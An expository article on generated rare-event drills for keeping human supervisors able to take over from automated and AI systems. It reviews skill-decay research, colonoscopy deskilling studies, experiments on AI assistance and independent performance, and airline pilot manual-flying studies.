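# Keeping humans able to take over from AI with generated rare-event drills

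## Takeover readiness and what a generated drill is meant to do

Takeover readiness is the ability of a person supervising an automated system to notice that the system is failing, work out what is wrong, decide to step in, and do the task without the system, all in time. For example, a night-shift operator at an automated chemical plant watches the displays and fills in the log while the control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at their targets for months. The company employs the operator largely for the rare night when the control system can't handle a problem, and by then the operator may not have run the process by hand for a year. Doctors who examine patients with the help of AI are in a similar position, as are engineers who approve the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction.

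A drill is a staged failure that the supervisor must handle. Trainers have long written drills by hand. In a generated drill, software produces the scenario, for example by having a language model write it or by searching a simulator for failures. The hope is that drills for rare failures become easy enough to produce that supervisors can practise often, and varied enough that nobody can memorise them. No published study appears to follow the whole process from a generated drill to a later takeover of an AI system, so the case for generated drills has to rest on evidence about the individual steps.

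### How automation removes the practice an emergency needs

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable automates as much of their job as possible, leaving them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators usually still have to monitor whether the automatic system works properly and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it does not.

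Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets the output swinging around its target. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. They must then wait to see what each adjustment does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. They also take over when something is already wrong with the process, so the job demands more skill than on an ordinary day.

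Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they build a usable understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the results. They mostly forget classroom teaching that comes without exercises. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and their successors would never have those skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this worry to AI in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warning that people who learn a task with an agent doing much of it may never acquire the knowledge they would need to intervene.

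An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Someone who controls a plant by hand has predictions and half-made decisions about it in mind, and these take time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has not had this time to prepare.

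Operators cannot solve the problem by watching more closely, because vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log is a weak safeguard, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Companies buy control systems because they decide faster or better than operators, so an operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

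She concluded that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a human, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". The paper supports its argument with references, but it contains no experiment of its own and no estimate of how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Those are empirical questions, and the answers differ between the parts of a takeover.

### Four stages and three reasons for failure

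A takeover has four stages: noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. Suppose a supervisor succeeds at each stage 90 percent of the time, given success at the one before. The chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, so a supervisor who looks competent at every stage would still fail about one takeover in three.

By the same arithmetic, perfecting only the last stage, for instance through practice in manual control, raises the overall success rate from 66 to 73 percent. If the supervisor notices only half of all failures and performs every other stage at 90 percent, the rate falls to 36 percent, and practice at the other three stages cannot raise it above 50. An exercise that opens with an instructor announcing the failure neither trains nor measures the supervisor's ability to notice one.

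The stages also share the same limited time. If the process allows ten minutes and diagnosis takes nine, even a flawless operator has only one minute to decide and act. Some failures allow only seconds. Bainbridge thought training was irrelevant to those failures because they need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Drills are most useful when a person has enough time to use what they know.

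Slides from a National Academies event connect the stages to the ways supervisors of highly automated systems fail. Some stop looking at the process and do not notice the failure. Others notice but do not understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. The same visible failure can have quite different causes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, an expert who has not followed the current situation, and a reviewer who defers to the automated aid.

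Lost skill is the problem practice most obviously addresses. The person cannot do a task they once could do or were supposed to learn.

A fully competent expert can also fail because they lack current information. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor automation lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on around them) through poor displays, lapses of vigilance and lack of mental engagement. An operator can't learn from general training what tonight's batch has been doing since midnight. The natural remedies are better displays, a proper handover and some continuing part in the work. A drill can at most give operators practice in regaining situation awareness quickly.

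Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, experts are as likely as anyone else to miss problems the aid fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice, and training or instructions have not prevented this. This is discouraging for drills, which are a kind of training, but it leaves open whether repeatedly catching staged errors would work better than being told to be careful. Changes to the work itself may do more, such as lightening the load or changing when people see the AI system's decision. Mitchell and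 colleagues note that people agree with that decision more readily when they see it before forming their own.

An employer can roughly distinguish lost skill, lost awareness and deference to the system, but not from a single test with the automated help on. Testing a supervisor with the help off, a full briefing and plenty of time measures unaided performance, and a poor result points to lost skill. If the same person does well under those conditions but badly when an alarm comes mid-shift, lost awareness is the more likely cause. Someone who does well in both tests but still passes errors that the system failed to flag is probably deferring to it.

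### How fast skill fades

Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of use. In the best-known meta-analysis of it, Arthur and colleagues (1998) gathered 189 data points from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports their results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only skills with a physical component. Skill loss is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread. A loss of 1.0 takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

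| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills (data points) | Tatel's repeat, physical skills scored for accuracy (data points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | +0.02 (3) | counted in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
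| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 figures, longer gaps went with larger losses overall, but the figures do not show the steady decline that people often cite them for. The loss after a week is about as large as the loss after six months to a year. Half the data come from gaps of one to seven days, and the loss of well over one standard deviation after more than a year (1.40 in Tatel's text, 1.27 in the table) rests on three data points. Tatel suspects that much of the early loss comes from laboratory tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget almost at once. Without those tasks, the loss is very small after a week and considerable after a year, though this too is based on few data.

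In 1998, Arthur and colleagues found that skill loss differed clearly by type of task. Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. Measures of accuracy fell by 1.02 and measures of speed by only 0.33. Performance fell more on continuous tasks, such as keeping a moving target in one's sights, than on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps (1.04 against 0.71). Earlier reviewers had found the opposite, and Arthur and colleagues attributed their result to most of the continuous tasks in their sample also being cognitive. If the cognitive result carries over to takeovers, a supervisor's ability to diagnose a problem is likely to decline before their manual skills do.

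Other reviewers have found milder losses. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of 0.38 across 111 effects from training research relevant to organisations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. But no gap exceeded 180 days, and the supervisor of a very reliable system may well go longer than that without practice.

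The largest and most recent body of evidence comes from Tatel's later analysis of 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources of all dates. Tatel estimated that performance falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month when measured by accuracy, and by 0.06 when measured by speed or a mixture of the two. The predicted loss in accuracy at twelve months is 1.18 standard deviations. The journal article that followed, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reports that people lose half of their initial gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. These figures cover only skills with a physical component, so they are more relevant to acting than to diagnosing.

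I would not read even these rates as an upper limit, one might say, since relearning gets mixed up with retention.

Most studies test people over several attempts, and performance recovers quickly once they start. In a 1913 study, the psychologist L. B. Hill and colleagues learned to type over five months of daily practice. One of them tested himself again after 25 years without typing and once more after 50, and early studies like this found that relearning took less time than the original learning. A score averaged over ten attempts can therefore be good even when the first attempt was bad, and in a takeover the first attempt may be the only one.

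Quick relearning suggests that short refresher drills can restore a lot of lost skill. Tatel found more direct support for drills in studies where people could occasionally perform the task during the gap. Their accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than in the other studies. Mixed measures showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant, and speed showed hardly any. Because this compares different studies, something other than practice may explain part of the difference.

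The people studied in this literature had mostly learned a task and then stopped doing it. A supervisor also stops doing the task but keeps watching a machine do it, which might preserve some knowledge or only confidence. There is less evidence from such settings, though doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies without AI fell after their clinics introduced AI.

### The drill cycle

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and added that "if this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Gan and Gan take a similar view of people who check AI's work. They argue that an organisation need not preserve every task through which its staff learned to check, because simulations or designed exercises may replace the routine work. In medical education, they note, simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional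 clinical training for specific skills. They would assess task by task whether exercises also reproduce the range of cases that people meet in routine work.

A generated drill runs through a cycle of six steps. In the chemical plant, the software might generate a scenario in which a cooling valve sticks half open while its sensor reports it as fully open. A person or another program then checks whether the fault is physically possible, whether the readings are consistent with each other, and whether there is a right response. This check matters because operators would learn the wrong response from a faulty scenario. It is also hard, since engineers may not know how a plant behaves under a fault they can predict but have never seen.

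Next the trainer delivers the drill, preferably without warning. The score should include when the operator noticed the fault, what they thought it was, when they decided to intervene and what they did, because a pass or fail doesn't show which stage went wrong. The operator then gets feedback. If Bainbridge is right that people learn a process by seeing the effects of their actions, the drill is of little use without it. The score then guides the choice of the next scenario. For example, an operator who took eight minutes to suspect the valve but diagnosed it correctly needs more practice at noticing faults, so the next drill should use one that looks different.

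Trainers can run drills in a simulator or plant them in real work. A simulator session takes the supervisor away from the job and can include disasters that nobody would stage in a real plant. But the supervisor knows that something is going to fail, which makes the failure much easier to notice than on an ordinary shift. A planted item is a fictional threat or known error, like the images of fictional weapons that airport X-ray screeners see among real bags. It tests whether supervisors notice problems under ordinary conditions. It suits work that arrives as separate cases, and the organisation must be able to remove the item before it does harm.

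Planted items also change the work they measure by making problems more common, which may keep people alert. Bainbridge considered this remedy for poor vigilance but warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Her warning applies most directly when the planted error looks like one the automation made. A supervisor who expects errors may override a system that is working properly.

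A drill score needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real problems that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person wrongly flags. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 cases, of which 20 contain planted errors. Flagging 18 of the 20 gives a hit rate of 90 percent. If the reviewer also flags 36 of the 180 sound cases, the false-alarm rate is 20 percent. The hit rate alone is not enough, because someone who flags every case gets a perfect hit rate without distinguishing errors from sound cases. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent raises detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no gain in skill. If a training programme reports only hit rates, people who have merely become more willing to flag cases could appear to have become more skilled.

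### What to ask of each case

Even an excellent drill score measures only how well people handle the kinds of failure they practised. Coverage is the share of real takeovers whose kind of failure appears in the drills. Transfer is the effect of practising one kind of failure on how well people handle another, and it may be good, nil or harmful. If *c* is coverage, *p* the success rate on drilled kinds of failure and *q* the success rate on the rest, which transfer can raise or lower, then the overall success rate is *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

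In an invented example, drills cover 70 percent of failures, and people handle 90 percent of drilled failures and 40 percent of the others, so they succeed 75 percent of the time overall. If practice transfers well and raises success on undrilled failures to 60 percent, the overall rate is 81 percent. If practice makes people force every failure into a familiar pattern, and success on undrilled failures drops to 20 percent, the overall rate is 69 percent. The drill scores are the same in all three cases. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that training people to recognise known faults does not equip them for unknown ones. She recommended teaching general strategies, using events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not.

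Four questions therefore apply to every workplace where drills might help.

- **Does skill decay?** The general evidence says that it usually does, but the rate depends on the task and on how much of it the supervisor still performs.
- **Is the drill realistic enough?** Realism here means resemblance in the respects that affect what the person must do. By Bainbridge's account a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and still pictures are adequate for faults that show in a steady control panel. Faults that show only as changes over time need a moving simulation, and fast, accurate reactions need a highly faithful one.
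- **Does practice transfer to failures not drilled?** A generator can produce thousands of scenarios that are variations on a few kinds of failure, so the number of drills is a poor guide to coverage.
- **Does the score predict real performance?** The rarity that makes drills necessary also makes this hard to find out. If 200 supervisors each face one real takeover in ten years, an employer has about 20 a year to compare with the drill scores.

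## Colonoscopy with AI: doctors' detection rates when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. A main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now use AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against colorectal cancer.

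Researchers can calculate this rate from ordinary medical records, so they can compare how well doctors do without AI before and after they get used to working with it. This comparison measures only part of doctors' readiness to take over. Because doctors know when the AI is off, their detection rate shows how well they find adenomas unaided, but not whether they would notice that a running AI system had begun to miss them.

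### The fall at four Polish centres

In the best-known comparison, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. The centres introduced an AI system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

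The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

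The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is a difference between the periods before and after the AI was introduced, which were not randomised. It is easy to mistake for a randomised result because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT. That trial assigned patients to AI or no AI by date, which allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI once the AI was in place. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, correctly describes the study as a non-randomised comparison and lists changes in patients, seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

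### What else changed that winter

Patients seen after AI was introduced were slightly younger than those seen before (a median age of 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men (45.4 percent instead of 38.0). Budzyń and colleagues note that doctors usually find more adenomas in men, so the higher share of men should have raised the detection rate. The lower age should have reduced it, since doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8 percent of younger ones. When the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients had reached 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. They could not adjust for everything, because they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

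Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed capacity at the centres, which took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without AI. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the result.

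The results from the AI-on days add to the doubt. With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, down from 28.4 percent without AI a few months earlier. Yet the researchers cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI, much as happened. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors' own detection had declined and the AI made up part of the loss. They add that the same decline could lower the results of the no-AI groups in randomised trials and so make AI look more useful than it is. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

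*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects further criticisms from the published debate. One is that 19 doctors is a very small sample. The 14 men's detection rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that chance could explain, while the five women's fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Those five doctors account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, though their sex may have nothing to do with it. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

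Another criticism is that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker for the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. This number varies more from patient to patient, so the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

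The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which doctors found at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But these are rare, and the confidence interval includes both a rise and a fall of about half.

Budzyń and colleagues list among their limitations the lack of data on withdrawal time, which is how long doctors spent pulling the camera out and inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections would have suggested that doctors had become less thorough, while finding less in the same amount of time would have made a decline in their ability to recognise adenomas more plausible.

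The researchers have described their result with varying confidence. In remarks published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In the journal's correspondence pages, however, they and their co-author Mori called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real, though they also compared it with the decline of pilots' manual skills under automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), appeared in the same pages.

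### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

The most informative follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp that he or she judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres.

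| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was turned off. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, so a large loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The study also could not have detected a decline confined to polyps under 5 millimetres. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

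Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the Polish study to timing. The Polish doctors were switching between AI days and AI-free days when researchers measured their detection rates, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. A decline that appears during regular AI use and fades afterwards would fit both results.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients beforehand continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes this as robust evidence against deskilling, though it notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also wrongly states that the fall in detection rates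 in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a harmful effect of AI.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and also found more large adenomas. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the Japanese study did not randomise patients, and such a large difference in cancers could mean that the two groups differed in ways the researchers' matching did not account for.

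### Lost skill, unformed skill and reduced effort

Worse performance without AI can have several causes. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling, another term for skill decay, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, and cite the Polish study as an example of deskilling. People may also keep the skill but try less hard after getting used to help.

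Disuse does not explain the Polish result well. The doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI, and the fall in their detection rate appeared within about three months. Tatel estimates that people lose only about a quarter of a standard deviation in accuracy after three months without any practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they work without AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was on, but nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes when they worked without it.

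The choice of drill depends on the cause. Someone who has lost a skill can practise it again in a simulator, with feedback. A trainee who never learned the skill needs ordinary practice without AI first, because a drill on rare failures requires being able to do the routine task. A doctor who has become less thorough may still do well in a simulator, so checks during everyday work would reveal more.

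### Experiments that take the help away

Three research teams randomly gave some people AI help, then removed it and tested everyone unaided. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles. The table shows the number of people in each comparison after exclusions.

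| Experiment | People | Duration | Unaided result after AI help | Unaided result without earlier help | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions 1 | 305 | 13-minute session | 57% solved | 74% solved | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions 2 | 585 | 15-minute session | 71% solved | 77% solved | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 13-minute session | 76% solved | 89% solved | 0.42 |
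| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | 35-minute task | 50% on quiz | 67% on quiz | 0.74 |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap AI help against none | 85 | 20 minutes with help | Gain of 1.32 correct objects a minute | Gain of 1.95 | About 0.28, calculated from their test statistic |

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of reduced effort. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor answering wrongly affected their pay. In the first fractions experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20 percent of the test problems, compared with 11 percent in the control group. For reading, the rates were 8 and 1 percent. In the second fractions experiment, they were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Across the experiments, extra skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap in problems solved.

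The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. The first excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second used an unaided pretest instead, and the effect shrank by more than half. Even in the second experiment, the control group had solved 11 more problems on their own before the final test, so some of their advantage may come from practice. People also have less reason to persist with an unpaid fractions problem than doctors have to persist with a patient.

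Shen and Tamkin's experiment concerns skills that people never acquired. According to an account published by the AI company Anthropic, the participants were mostly junior programmers who did not already know the library. Those with AI help finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their scores fell furthest below the others' on questions about finding errors in code, which supervisors of AI-written code also have to do. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it do the work, but everyone chose how to use the AI, so the explanations may not be the reason.

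The puzzle experiment also measured learning, but the results were weaker. Nearly everyone improved, and the smaller gain among people with cheap AI help was significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final test, this group was as accurate as the others but slower. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which would dilute any effect. Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with AI overestimated how well they would do without it, so an employer cannot safely infer unaided performance from assisted work.

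None of these experiments shows an expert losing an established skill. Participants had help for 35 minutes at most and were tested straight afterwards, so the experiments did not measure the longer-term effects that a 2026 proposal sets out to track. The Polish study did examine experts, but it was not randomised. The Norwegian study found no decline in colonoscopy trainees after AI use, but it had no comparison group that learned without AI throughout, so it cannot show whether the trainees would have learned more without it.

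### Whether unaided practice restores detection

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and recording performance with and without AI separately. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-free sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial of these measures, and no published trial appears to have tested whether periodic unaided sessions or simulated cases restore doctors' detection rates.

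The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that AI-free days are enough to maintain doctors' unaided detection, because the doctors already had such days and their detection on those days fell. In Norway, doctors worked without AI for months and performed about as well as at the start, but the researchers had not measured their unaided detection during the AI period, so nobody knows whether it had dropped and recovered or had never dropped.

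A trial could randomly assign doctors who regularly use AI either to practise on simulated cases with feedback or to carry on as usual, and compare their detection rates on days without AI. It would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a recovery from 22.4 to 28.4 percent, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The four Polish centres did 648 unaided colonoscopies in about three months, so a similar group of clinics could reach 820 per group within a year.

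## Airline pilots: rehearsed emergencies against surprising ones

Airlines already run the kind of drills that colonoscopy clinics lack. Pilots at one large European airline go through four simulator events a year. Pilots need the practice because real emergencies have become rare. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) reports 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights over a recent five-year period, down from 40 in 1959.

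Researchers can also stage a failure in a simulator and watch a qualified pilot deal with it, which nobody can do with a real patient. Their experiments examine which skills fade when automation does the flying, and whether rehearsing an emergency prepares a pilot for one that comes without warning or in an unfamiliar form. Both questions matter to the case for drills. People wrote the scenarios in all of these experiments.

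### Hand-flying and the thinking it requires

An airliner's automation has several layers. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make, and the flight management computer stores the route and works out when to turn and descend. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) switched these layers off in turn for 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

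The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two said they ever flew with both the autopilot and flight director off to maintain their skills. Yet when the pilots approached the runway this way in the simulator, just one strayed fully off the radio beam that marks the centreline, and two off the beam that marks the descent path. They had more trouble breaking off the landing and climbing away. In one of the hand-flying conditions, their speed was off by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 assignments.

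Navigating without the computer went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but none still practised. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and four read out an altitude from the chart and never descended to it. Only one pilot made no such error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

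The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures.

| What the 16 pilots did | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Identified the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

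Almost all the pilots noticed the problem, even without an alarm, though pilots are probably more watchful in an experiment than on an ordinary flight. Some then had trouble responding. All five pilots who did not compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones flew off their assigned altitude. In the airspeed failure, nearly everyone eventually found the fault, but half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

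The pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise only a few familiar cases. But the two groups had seven and nine pilots, so the experiment could have detected only a large benefit.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The correlations fit this account, but weaker pilots may also be more prone to distraction for other reasons. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the researchers inferred the decline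 from how much better the pilots did on some tasks than on others. That inference agrees with a 1971 study in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their hand-eye skills lasted well.

More precise measurements show that hand-flying suffers too. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made 16.6. The autopilot cut out during the approach, and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains and two first officers strayed further from the guidance beams than a licensing test allows. This limit is stricter than the full-scale deviation that Casner and colleagues counted, which may be one reason Casner's pilots looked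 better at hand-flying.

The captains were also 20 years older than the first officers on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both fleets. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy best, and recent practice mattered more than total flight hours or time since flight school. Random selection makes this result more trustworthy, because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer for a test of their flying. Long-haul and short-haul pilots still differ in ways other than practice, such as the aircraft they fly.

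Haslbeck and Hoermann's proposed remedies include manual-skills training, as well as rostering pilots on both fleets or moving them between short-haul and long-haul work more often. These scheduling changes would let pilots practice landing during their ordinary work, but would help less with diagnosing strange failures, which are rare on every route.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. The speed readings came back within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had raised the nose. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept it up. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after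 the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The crew noticed at once that the automation had disconnected, but they never worked out that they were in a stall. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. Casner and colleagues later staged much the same failure, with every airspeed reading wrong, and 14 of their 16 pilots did lower the nose at the first stall warning.

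Pilots practised stalls before 2009, but often in a way that could do harm. In Flight Safety Australia's *Legends of the stall* (2021), John Frearson, who leads the flight simulation team at Australia's aviation regulator, recalls that instructors taught trainees to lose as little height as possible. They showed him that opening the throttles was enough to fly a Boeing 777 out of a stall at 15,000 feet. At cruising altitude, an airliner's engines have little thrust to spare, so a pilot has to give up height to recover. A training record would have listed "stall" as a drilled emergency, even though the drill rewarded a response that does not work at the altitude where Air France 447 stalled.

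### The same emergency with and without warning

Even a correct drill may teach pilots only part of what they need. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on three emergencies that airlines must include in regular training. When the emergencies came in the form used in training, all 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly and in forms the pilots had not met in training, they took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

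An announced drill leaves the pilot little to notice, diagnose or decide. Geven, an airline pilot, pointed out that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that standard drills omit this step. A perfect score on a familiar drill therefore shows mainly that pilots can carry out the procedure.

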